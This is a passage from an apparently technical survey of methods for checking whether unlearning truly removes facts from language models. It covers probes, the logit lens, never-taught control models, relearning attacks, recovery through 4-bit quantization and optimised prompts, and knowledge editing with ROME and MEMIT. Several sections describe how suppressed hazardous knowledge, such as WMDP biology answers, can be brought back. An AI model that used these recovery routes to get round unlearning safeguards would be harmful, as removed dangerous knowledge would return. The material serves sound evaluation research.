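Testing on people the probe has never seen prevents this kind of memorisation, but other shortcuts remain. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish passages that a model had memorised, such as the opening of a standard software licence, from paraphrases in the same style. They tested each probe on a passage it had not seen. With shuffled training labels, accuracy stayed near the 50 percent expected by chance. But when the probes had to distinguish two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised, accuracy in the middle layers reached about 70 percent in GPT-2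 Medium and 80 percent in Mistral-7B. Comparing the main result only with 50 percent would therefore have counted those extra 20 to 30 percentage points as memorisation. Even an untrained, randomly initialised 70-million-parameter model showed an average excess of 0.19 over the paraphrase control, compared with 0.32 for the trained version.

For a removed fact, the most useful control is a model that was never taught it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gives an example from image recognition. A linear probe on the internal states of a network retrained without one of ten image classes still identified 45.1 percent of images from the missing class, presumably using features learned from the other nine. After four unlearning methods, the probe identified 70 to 83 percent, well above the result for the retrained network. The retrained network would also have failed the test if the standard had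 been the chance rate of 10 percent.

Accuracy below chance can also be misleading. Rupa and Andy's own unlearning method sometimes caused a newly fitted probe to get almost every label wrong. With only two labels, reversing the probe's answers makes almost all of them right, so the information is still there. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This also raises the score of an uninformative probe, so they compare the result with scores from shuffled labels. In one of their tests on a small set of passages, a corrected score had to exceed 0.929 to beat 95 percent of the shuffles.

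### How the logit lens works

The last step in a transformer is to rescale the final internal state and multiply it by a matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, that researchers apply the same step to the state after any earlier layer ℓ:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

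LN is the model's final rescaling and W_U is its output matrix. For Ilsa's prompt, the examiner reads the log-probability of "Lisbon" after each layer. In a model that stores the fact and outputs it, this log-probability should rise towards the last layers. If training has suppressed the fact only in the top layers, the log-probability should rise and then fall.

The logit lens works because each layer adds a correction to the state it receives instead of rebuilding it, which tends to keep the vectors in a format that the output matrix can read. It uses no trained probe that could memorise the answers. However, it detects only information already in the form of a next-word prediction. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly predicted that the word "plasma" would come up again, but the lens showed this only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the word before that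 in a form or position that the lens did not reveal.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, adds a trained component. Kaleem kept the logit lens because a trained component could hide a difference between models.

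### Models whose contents are known

Before November 2026, researchers had tested unlearning metrics on models with known training data. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 metrics on 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained on the forget set and 30 trained without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the comparison to 20 metrics, and its own, which intervenes on the model's internal states, ranked first. A metric that distinguishes models taught a fact from models never taught it may still fail on a model that stores the fact without stating it. For example, ordinary questions easily distinguish a model that names Ilsa's city from one that never learned it, but they may not detect a stored city that the model doesn't name.

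Kaleem's *Compared to What?*, published in November 2026, added that missing case. The study used three kinds of model, all made from the invented people and their birth cities. Kaleem trained the models with the facts present until they answered almost perfectly, which took four passes through the data for GPT-2 Small and three for Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The never-taught models had the same training without the forget-set people, in three runs with different random seeds. For the suppressed models, Kaleem applied NPO only to the upper layers, which left the facts encoded in the layers below. In Qwen3, which has 28 layers, NPO was applied to only the last layer in two runs and to the last seven in another.

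The study then compared models at a matched operating point, because a method can always forget more by doing more damage. Kaleem saved each model at the earliest step where it met three conditions:

- It gave the right city for at most 15 percent of the forget-set people.
- Its accuracy on the retain set was at least 80 percent of the original model's.
- Its perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times the original's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and this limit allows an average loss of about 0.18 nats per word or word piece.

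The suppressed models met these conditions easily, but the real unlearning methods had difficulty meeting them. On GPT-2, only two of three NPO runs met them, and RMU never brought forget-set accuracy below 99 percent without exceeding the perplexity limit. On Qwen3, RMU barely met them, with 14.9 percent accuracy and a perplexity ratio of 1.195, and only after Kaleem raised its limit from 600 to 1,500 steps. NPO needed a looser perplexity limit of 1.35, which Kaleem introduced after seeing the first results. Gradient difference failed on both models, so the study reaches no conclusion about it.

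### Scores on the known models

Every test in the study gives each of the 48 forget-set people a score, such as the log-probability of the right city. Kaleem summarises the comparison between an altered model and the never-taught reference with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the altered model is higher than a randomly chosen score from the reference, with ties counting as half:

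$$AUROC = \frac{1}{48^2}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\sum_{j=1}^{48}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = r_j]\right)$$

The a's are the altered model's scores, the r's are the reference's, and the symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 means that the test does not distinguish the two models, and 1 means that every score from the altered model is higher than every score from the reference. A value near 0 separates them just as well, but with the altered model's scores lower. If the two sets of scores were independent and came from the same distribution, the AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.06, so values between roughly 0.38 and 0.62 could easily arise by chance. The other never-taught runs mostly scored between 0.44 and 0.56 against the first, which is consistent with this.

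Questions did not distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught one. The AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 on the sentence patterns used in training and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases. The result for the training patterns is partly due to the design, since Kaleem selected models that rarely gave the right city. The paraphrases are better evidence because they were not used to select the models.

The internal tests and relearning did distinguish them. To measure relearning, Kaleem briefly trained each model on half of the people in the forget set and recorded how much its accuracy rose on the other half, compared with the rise after training the same model on people who were not in its earlier training data. The table gives AUROC scores against the never-taught reference, combining the suppressed models from both model types.

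| Test | Suppressed models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest middle-layer value | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The probe scores are for the last layer, except for the NPO range on GPT-2, which covers every layer Kaleem probed. The suppressed models' logit lens readings matched the original model's exactly up to the first trained layer, and the right city disappeared only above that point.

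### Opposite verdicts on NPO and RMU

Probing and relearning gave conflicting results on whether NPO and RMU had removed the facts. On Qwen3, mean probe accuracy for the forget-set cities was 11 to 17 percent after NPO and 10 percent after RMU, compared with 10 percent in the never-taught model, which suggests that the facts were gone. But both models regained the facts faster than a model that never had them, which suggests that the facts had not been removed. Kaleem had just shown that both tests can detect suppressed facts, so it is hard to resolve the conflict by discarding one of them.

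The two tests conflict much more clearly for RMU than for NPO. RMU had an AUROC of 0.50 with the last-layer probe and 0.82 with relearning. On Qwen3, the NPO runs scored 0.57 to 0.62 with the last-layer probe and 0.58 to 0.61 with relearning. Kaleem treats the probe scores as the never-taught level and the relearning scores as a real difference, even though the two ranges are nearly the same.

The case for a difference in NPO rests on a second scale, which places a model's average score between the never-taught model's, at 0, and a reference model's, at 1:

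$$\text{position} = \frac{m - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}$$

Here m is the average score of the model under test, m₀ is the never-taught model's and m₁ is the reference model's. On this scale, the NPO models are at 0.01 to 0.11 for probes and 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning. But Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the two reference points are close together. RMU's relearning position is 3.2, beyond the model that had the facts all along. This is probably because the original model already gave nearly every city correctly, so its accuracy had almost no room to rise, and not because RMU strengthened the facts. Kaleem also measured relearning in only one never-taught model, so there is no way to tell how much the result varies by chance.

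Kaleem suggests that relearning depends on how close the weights remain to those of the original model, even when the internal states no longer carry a readable signal. This would fit RMU well, since Kaleem's version changed only the feed-forward parts of three of the 28 layers. The partial trace that the logit lens found in the middle layers is also consistent with this explanation. NPO changed the whole network, and its middle-layer readings fell below the never-taught level. A later section covers relearning as a method and the objections to it.

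### Answers pushed below the never-taught level

Log-probability was the only measure that flagged every unlearned model. A model that never learned about Ilsa should not give Lisbon a lower probability than other models of its kind do. After unlearning, the probabilities of the right answers were far below that level. In one NPO run on GPT-2, their average log-probability was 23.7 nats lower than in the never-taught model, which makes a typical right answer about 20 billion times less probable.

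Part of this is general damage, which Kaleem measured by checking how far the assigned cities of the 48 control people had also fallen. The table gives average changes in nats relative to the never-taught model.

| Model | Drop for control people | Further drop for forget-set people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed in the last layer | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, NPO (first run) | 15.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 |
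| Qwen3, suppressed in the last layer (first run) | 20.6 | 38.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3, NPO (third run) | 10.0 | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

About two thirds of the drop in the GPT-2 NPO run affected people unrelated to the forget set, but the further drop was statistically distinguishable from zero in every unlearned model. This further drop is a trace of the training, since only someone who knew that Ilsa's city was Lisbon could have trained the model against that answer. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found a smaller gap of about 2.8 nats in different models. *FaLW* (2026) reports the same pattern in image classifiers, where the unlearning method SalUn consistently gives lower probabilities on the forget set than a retrained model does.

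*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined facts lost through ordinary further training, rather than deliberate unlearning, by following a model as it learned one fact after another. The model eventually could not answer any test question about some earlier facts that it had learned from repeated statements, but those facts had kept about 69 percent of the log-probability they had gained. So if a model fails to state a fact, an unusually high score for that fact suggests leftover knowledge, while an unusually low score suggests deliberate unlearning.

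A low score shows that the model differs from one that never learned the fact. This is enough to reject a claim of exact removal, but it does not show that the fact is still stored. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a developer could stop training when the log-probability reached the never-taught level, and the lower layers might still encode every city.

### How far the calibration reaches

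Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, with fewer than 600 million parameters. All the results concern 48 invented facts with one-word answers, which the models learned in a short extra round of training. A real fact that a model met in thousands of documents may be stored more widely, and an answer several words long would be harder to probe. The suppressed models also represent just one way to hide a fact. The probes worked on them but might not work when a method rearranges the information throughout the network.

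Small technical errors can also change such results greatly. In an earlier, unpublished version of the analysis, Kaleem processed prompts of different lengths together, and the padding shifted the word positions that GPT-2 received. Only 38 percent of the forget-set facts then appeared to be present in the original model. With the positions corrected, all of them were present.

### Measuring how far the internal states moved

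Some audits measure how far a model's internal states have moved rather than what they encode. Kaleem tested one such rule, which accepts a change as specific to the forget set if the internal states for people in that set have moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for control people. The rule misjudged known cases. LEACE, a mathematical procedure that removes everything a linear classifier could use to read a chosen label, left no readable trace of the cities, but the rule rejected it on GPT-2 because its ratio was 1.08 to 1.40. On Qwen3, the rule accepted a suppressed model with a ratio of 1.60, even though 27 of its 28 layers were unchanged.

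Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compare positions with the never-taught reference, which makes the distance easier to interpret. For each record x, they take the state just before the output stage in both the unlearned and the reference model, and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Their main measure, M₂, compares the forget set F with the retain set R:

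$$M_2 = \underset{x \in F}{\text{mean}}\; sim(x) \;-\; \underset{x \in R}{\text{median}}\; sim(x)$$

For Ilsa, the measure would show whether her position in the altered model matches her position in the reference model as closely as a typical retained person's does. A negative value means that the forget-set records are less well aligned than typical retained records. Cosma and Finke tested four unlearning methods on ten datasets of tabular records, using small networks with two hidden layers. All four methods passed the usual output tests on average. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly negative in 10.

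The differences are very small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.002, and they depend on the details of the procedure. When Cosma and Finke used the mean of the retain set instead of the median, 5 of the 12 values changed sign. A simpler test had found all 12 significant with the median, but only 3 remained significant with the mean. Training in small batches, as is usual for language models, reversed the sign for three of the four methods. Cosma and Finke attribute this reversal to the random order of the batches, which makes the two models differ for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

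A second measure, M₄, needs no reference model. It finds each forgotten record's nearest neighbour in the retain set and ranks their similarity among the nearest-neighbour similarities of retained records. A rank of 0.50 means that the forgotten record blends in. In a network trained to classify faces by gender, images of the people selected for removal had ranks of 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, a sign that the network had also learned who they were. No unlearning method brought the rank to 0.50. On the tabular data, however, the never-taught models deviated from 0.50 much as the unlearned ones did, so 0.50 is not always the right target. The only test on a language model used a clinical version of BERT, where M₄ was already close to 0.50 before unlearning. Both measures describe a record's position relative to other records, and neither would show whether "Lisbon" is still readable from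 Ilsa's state.

### A favourable audit of RMU

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure how much information about the forget set survives unlearning. Let Y be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. Let B and U be the internal states for that text in the original and the unlearned model. The information that each carries about Y divides into a part found in that model alone and a part R that both share:

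$$I(Y;B) = unique_B + R \qquad\qquad I(Y;U) = unique_U + R$$

They call the first model's unique part "unlearned knowledge" and R "residual knowledge". To estimate R, they fit one linear probe to each model's final layer and require both probes to make the same predictions. The better the probes can predict Y under that restriction, the more information the models share. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, though a high value is evidence that some of it remains.

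They applied this to TOFU's fictitious authors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gradient ascent left 0.39 to 0.45 bits of residual knowledge, gradient difference 0.30 to 0.34, NPO 0.23 to 0.28, and RMU 0.07 to 0.09. Models retrained without the forget set had 0.002 to 0.003 bits. RMU left the least of these methods, but still around 30 times as much as retraining.

The ranking may be less precise than it looks, because some of the difference between methods may come from the estimation. Every method starts from the same original model, so unlearned and residual knowledge should always add up to the same total. For the Llama model, however, they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU.

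Goel and colleagues' probes and Kaleem's relearning test measure different things, which may explain why RMU does well on the first while facts return quickly in the second. The probes predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, and the relearning test measures whether the model recovers a particular answer. A model could represent Ilsa as part of the forget set without storing Lisbon, or it could store Lisbon without marking her as special. Kaleem also used probes that look for the city, and they found little sign of it after RMU. The two studies' results are therefore consistent on what a linear probe can read in the upper layers, but they conflict with what retraining the weights recovers.

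Different probes also give different results for RMU. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained a separate output stage for each layer on 80 percent of the forget-set questions and had it write answers to the other 20 percent. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, at 31.2 percent, and earlier linear probes had found little at any layer. But the trained output stages recovered more from RMU than from NPO. We would need to test a model that was never taught the facts to tell how much of this the output stages could produce by guessing.

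Rupa and Andy found that RMU also left their memorisation signal in place, as did gradient ascent, NPO and training to refuse. But when they edited a model's internal states to remove the direction their probe was reading, the signal at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. A probe can therefore find a trace of past training that plays little part in producing the answer.

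Goel and colleagues found that, across models and methods, their measure of residual knowledge correlated with the success of attacks that recover knowledge by training the model further (0.60 to 0.71). If RMU followed that pattern, it should be among the hardest methods to reverse, but in Kaleem's small model it was easier to reverse than NPO. Correlations of that size allow exceptions, and Goel and colleagues do not report separately how well RMU withstood the attacks.

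## Tests that try to bring the fact back

A relearning test trains a model a little further and checks whether a supposedly removed fact comes back. Training can undo a change that blocks an answer, so the test may find facts that questions and probes miss. In Kaleem's small Qwen3 model, a probe found almost nothing after RMU, while relearning found a clear trace. But the extra training can also teach the model a fact it had lost. If an examiner trains the model on Ilsa Corven's birthplace and it then answers "Lisbon", the answer may come from the examiner's data.

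### How a relearning test works

To avoid this, the examiner splits the forget set at random, trains the altered model on one part and tests it on the other. Suppose the forget set has 48 people and Ilsa is among the 24 held out. The other people's birthplaces give no clue to hers, so the training cannot supply the answer, but it can reverse a general tendency to avoid the right city, because unlearning affected both parts in the same way. A model that guesses among twelve cities would get about two of the 24 held-out people right and would have about a 1 percent chance of getting six or more.

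The examiner then gives the never-taught reference the same training and compares the two models' accuracy on the held-out people:

$$\text{excess} = A_{altered} - A_{reference}$$

A clear excess shows that the altered model's weights still held information about the missing answers, so at least some of the facts were suppressed rather than removed. If the result is near zero, the facts may be gone, or the training may have failed to undo whatever hides them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some facts would not help recover the rest.

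An older version of the test trains the model on the facts being tested and counts the steps until they return. Deeb and Roger object that there is usually no baseline for how many steps a model without the facts would need to learn them. The number of steps also depends on more than whether the model still stores the facts, since some unlearning methods are designed to slow further training.

### Facts from a model's original training

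Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of information. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the fact completely if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

This means nobody could work out the answer from the altered weights, even in principle. The definition is so strict that a model with the unusually low probabilities Kaleem measured after unlearning would fail it.

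Their experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping items. A fourth set paired invented people with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model. They applied gradient difference, RMU or training on random wrong answers, and kept versions that lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on retained material. They then trained each model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. Their measure was

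$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was above 88 percent with every method. Guessing accounts for part of any recovery rate. If the original model scored 60 percent, guessing among four options would alone give a recovery rate of 42 percent, which is still far below 88 percent.

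The invented birth years gave a different result. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger also gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned these people, and its best accuracy was 31.2 percent. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, the two low recovery rates are close to this control's accuracy, so those methods may have removed most of the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of training changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. This is a problem for the field because researchers can easily make a never-taught reference only for facts of this kind, which may be the easiest to remove.

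They also tried the test on facts they had hidden on purpose. They taught birth years to the lower half of a model's layers, then trained only the upper half to stop giving some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell from 98 percent to 35 percent. Retraining the model on some of the hidden birth years raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent. In another trial, the test recovered the facts from a model that its developers had protected against further training, though only after a wide search over training settings.

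### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked whether the extra training needs to include any of the forgotten facts. In one experiment, they taught the small model Phi-1.5 about TOFU's invented authors, used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of them, and retrained it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author. They then asked it for the authors' other books. The retrained model named 20 to 40 percent of them, depending on how long it was retrained, while a model that had seen only the retraining questions named none. The comparison is well designed but small, since with ten authors the difference amounts to a few book titles.

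For WMDP, Hu and colleagues retrained models on general background text about the subject, after filtering out direct answers to the test questions. Multiple-choice accuracy after gradient ascent was 24.7 percent, which is chance level. Retraining on relevant English text raised it to 47.8 percent and relevant German text to 43.8 percent, but meaningless text left it at 25.1 percent, so retraining on just any text is not enough. However, the model may have learned enough from the background text to eliminate some wrong options, and no model without the hazardous knowledge was available as a control.

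The measured recovery also depended on the form of the question. Retraining raised an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9 percent to 48.1 percent, close to the original 51.8 percent. But its written answers, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, improved only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 before unlearning. Most of these answers just repeated one word or word piece.

To explain why related text works, Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair. They unlearned the lists and then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model completed the pair with "Mark" in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in each list, in 23 percent of tests when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. The proposed explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each word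 but leaves the associations between words, so restoring one word also restores the words associated with it. A fact with few connections, such as Ilsa's birthplace, should then be harder to bring back this way.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) revises this explanation, finding that shared sentence structure matters more than shared subject matter, which plays only a limited role. Varying the rigid sentence patterns in the forget set before unlearning consistently reduced later recovery and sped up forgetting. If every forget-set sentence has the form "X was born in the city of Y", retraining on that pattern with unrelated people might be enough to bring Lisbon back. An examiner who chooses retraining text by topic alone could therefore miss a fact that is easy to recover.

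### When the whole model has broken down

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set has collapsed too. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, which they never observed in their main experiments on scientific abstracts and computer code.

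The table gives results for the model Yi-6B. The researchers applied gradient ascent to it for 100 successive removal requests, and its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 percent to zero. They then retrained it on varying amounts of text from three sources and measured forget-set accuracy again.

| Amount of retraining text, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
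|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The unrelated text in the last column cannot contain the forgotten abstracts, so the model did not relearn them from it. But training on that text may have repaired the model's general ability to predict text. Any competent language model can predict much of an ordinary abstract, so even a model that had never read these abstracts would score far above zero. The experiment has no such model for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the 65.7 percent is memory of the specific documents.

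Failure to recover a fact is also easy to misread. With a higher learning rate, accuracy reached only 2.1 percent even after Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the entire forget set. A model that had never read the abstracts could learn them normally, so this result, though irreversible, doesn't match what removal would produce.

Xu and colleagues found one case that came closer to the ideal, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8 percent and recovered only to 46.9 percent after retraining on part of the retain set, a result they call "seemingly irreversible". However, retain-set accuracy fell by about 10 points, and the retraining did not include any of the forget set, which was by far the most effective retraining data in the table.

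Their results also support Kaleem's suggestion that relearning depends on how far a model has moved from the original. After 100 removal requests with gradient ascent, the average shift of Yi-6B's internal states was about 10 to 32 units in the versions that recovered and 133 in those that did not. But the shift a model can recover from differs between models. A version of Qwen3-14B recovered from a shift of 40, while a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from a shift of 34.

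### Storing the weights at lower precision

Facts can also return without any training. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. In a simple version, each weight w is rounded to the nearest multiple of a step Δ that depends on the number of bits N:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

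If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, argue that unlearning usually changes each weight very little, because developers want to protect the model's other knowledge. As *QUAIL* (2026) also explains, a weight that changes by less than half a step often still rounds to the same value. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of one fiftieth of a step alters the rounded value 2 percent of the time. Rounding the unlearned model therefore gives almost the same weights as rounding the original.

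Zhang and colleagues tested this on models trained on BBC news articles. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of a forget-set article matches the real text. "Retain training" means ordinary training on the retain set, and "retain matching" means keeping the model's predictions on that set close to the original model's.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 |
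| Never-taught reference | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain matching | 14.1 | 33.8 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| NPO with retain matching | 16.6 | 34.1 |

At 4 bits, three of the unlearned models score within about one point of the original, while the reference's score barely changes. The exception is NPO, whose score rises from zero to 16.2. This is still below the reference's score, so the rise is not evidence that the model remembers the articles. Storing the weights with 8 bits changes the unlearned models' scores by little more than a point, as expected from the smaller rounding step.

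Zhang and colleagues report that models kept 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits, averaged over the methods that protect the retain set, on news and on the Harry Potter books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller rise for the news articles, from 13 to 54 percent. Much of the gap comes from the choice of baseline. The 54 percent is a share of the original model's full-precision score, and it would be about 92 percent as a share of the original model's 4-bit score.

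Wang and colleagues' second explanation is that unlearning may suppress the facts only within a very narrow range of weights, so that any small disturbance undoes the effect. They trained models to tolerate rounding of the most sensitive weights and updated only the layers most involved in forgetting. For NPO with retain matching, this lowered the 4-bit score from 34.1 to 22.9, closer to the reference, but it also lowered the score for knowledge of the retained articles from 48.8 to 31.6.

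The effect varies greatly between methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit storage raised one forget-set score from 0 to 71 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO, but lowered all four scores for RMU. *KUDA* (2026) describes a newer method with no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. RMU is still not safe, because its facts return readily in relearning tests. In the collapsed Yi-6B model, 4-bit storage also recovered nothing, while retraining on the forget set restored 78.2 percent accuracy. A lack of recovery after rounding is therefore weak evidence that a fact was removed. Recovery is strong evidence that the fact was suppressed if the never-taught reference stays low, because rounding does not show the model any of the missing facts.

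### Does the test teach the answer?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that researchers often cannot tell recovered knowledge from knowledge the test supplied. They trained Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose substantially, although it could not have stored any of these facts beforehand.

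A plausible explanation is that invented facts follow patterns. An author's name may suggest a country, and wrong options may be recognisable by their style. The experiment also depends on keeping all ten questions about an author on the same side of the split, since otherwise training could reveal something about the people in the test. Either way, training may still reveal something about the facts that were held out.

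Prompts can carry information too. Some examiners search by computer for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 word pieces, from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct option for 55 percent of about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

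To test this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on WMDP's biology questions until it had memorised them and then searched for a string that worked well on that model. When they gave the same string to the original Llama, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. This shows that a prompt can raise a score even when there is no unlearning to reverse. The result is weaker evidence that the string contained answers, because the string may have helped the model use what it already knew. Testing a string found with a model that had not memorised the questions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

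In another of their results, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9 percent of the biology questions after one such prompt attack, but gave the right answer in its own words for only 26.3 percent. Retraining produced a similar gap, especially in models unlearned with NPO.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. Minimal information injection means a test should add as little new information as possible, and they recommend reporting how much it could have added. Downstream task awareness means the test should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended questions.

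A control model that was never taught the facts largely answers the first concern. The control can also learn any patterns the training reveals, so only the altered model's advantage over it counts as recovered knowledge. Hu and colleagues' result for the invented authors therefore holds despite this concern, as does Deeb and Roger's finding that RMU left the random birth years recoverable. The control must resemble the altered model in other respects, including its practice with the question format. The two models must also be compared on final accuracy, since a damaged model can gain more by recovering its general abilities. Neither held-out facts nor a control addresses the second concern, which requires testing in several formats.

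The objection is stronger for facts from a model's original training. Deeb and Roger's 88 percent figure lacks a control that was never taught the facts, because every version of Llama 3 8B had been trained on text about the events. Learning the years of 628 events seems unlikely to reveal the years of 157 others, but the WMDP questions are more closely related to each other. A proper control would be a model whose developers had left the subject out of its training data from the start.

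### Models that never read about the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. Deeb and Roger had dismissed filtering the original training data as impractical. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million word pieces of text about the subject, more than ten times the resistance that existing methods applied after training could provide. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

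Unlearned models have needed far less training. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9 to 62.4 percent after training on five examples from the retain set. Its accuracy before unlearning was 64.4 percent. A model that barely learns a subject from 300 million word pieces cannot learn it from five examples, so most of the gain must come from knowledge the RMU model already had or from regaining the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The comparison between the two training runs is rough because the models and texts differ.

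Filtered models are also hard to teach partly because the subject they lack is large. A model that never learned Ilsa's birthplace could pick it up from a few repetitions of one sentence, so learning it quickly from the answer itself does not show that the model knew it before. If the fact is really absent, the model should not recover it from text that gives no clue to the answer. It can still use information supplied to it, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could work with the missing material when it appeared in the prompt.

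## Checking that a fact has been overwritten

If a developer edits a model to change Ilsa Corven's birthplace from Lisbon to Oslo, an examiner should check that the model uses Oslo wherever her birthplace matters and that it no longer stores Lisbon. Most evaluations of knowledge editing cover only part of the first check. In 2026, several research groups examined the second and recovered old answers from edited models, either by changing the weights again or by putting a learned prefix before the question.

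### How ROME and MEMIT change a layer

Meng and colleagues, whose causal tracing pointed to the middle feed-forward layers, also proposed ROME (rank-one model editing), which rewrites one of those layers so that the model links a subject to a new object. Their later method, MEMIT, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes the idea behind both methods.

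A feed-forward layer compares its input with a set of patterns and multiplies the resulting match strengths by a matrix W. In the editing literature, the "key" k is the whole list of match strengths, and the "value" v is the layer's output:

$$Wk = v$$

The methods assume that k represents the subject, Ilsa Corven, and that v represents the relation and object, "born in Lisbon". An edit adds a matrix Δ to W so that the same key produces a new value v*, which represents "born in Oslo":

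$$(W + \Delta)k \approx v^*$$

To find k, the method runs the model on Ilsa's name after various opening phrases and averages the match strengths at the last piece of the name. To find v*, it searches for a change to the internal state at that position that makes "Oslo" likely after "Ilsa Corven was born in the city of". A formula then gives Δ without further training. The simplest one would be

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - v)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

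Multiplying this Δ by k gives exactly v* − v, the change the layer needs. For another person with key k′, the output shifts by this change multiplied by k⊤k′/k⊤k. If that ratio is 0.2, the other person's output shifts by a fifth of the change from Lisbon towards Oslo.

ROME and MEMIT limit this spillover by taking account of the keys that occur in ordinary text. For n edits, MEMIT collects the keys in a matrix K and the required changes in a matrix R, and computes

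$$\Delta = RK^{\top}\left(C + KK^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

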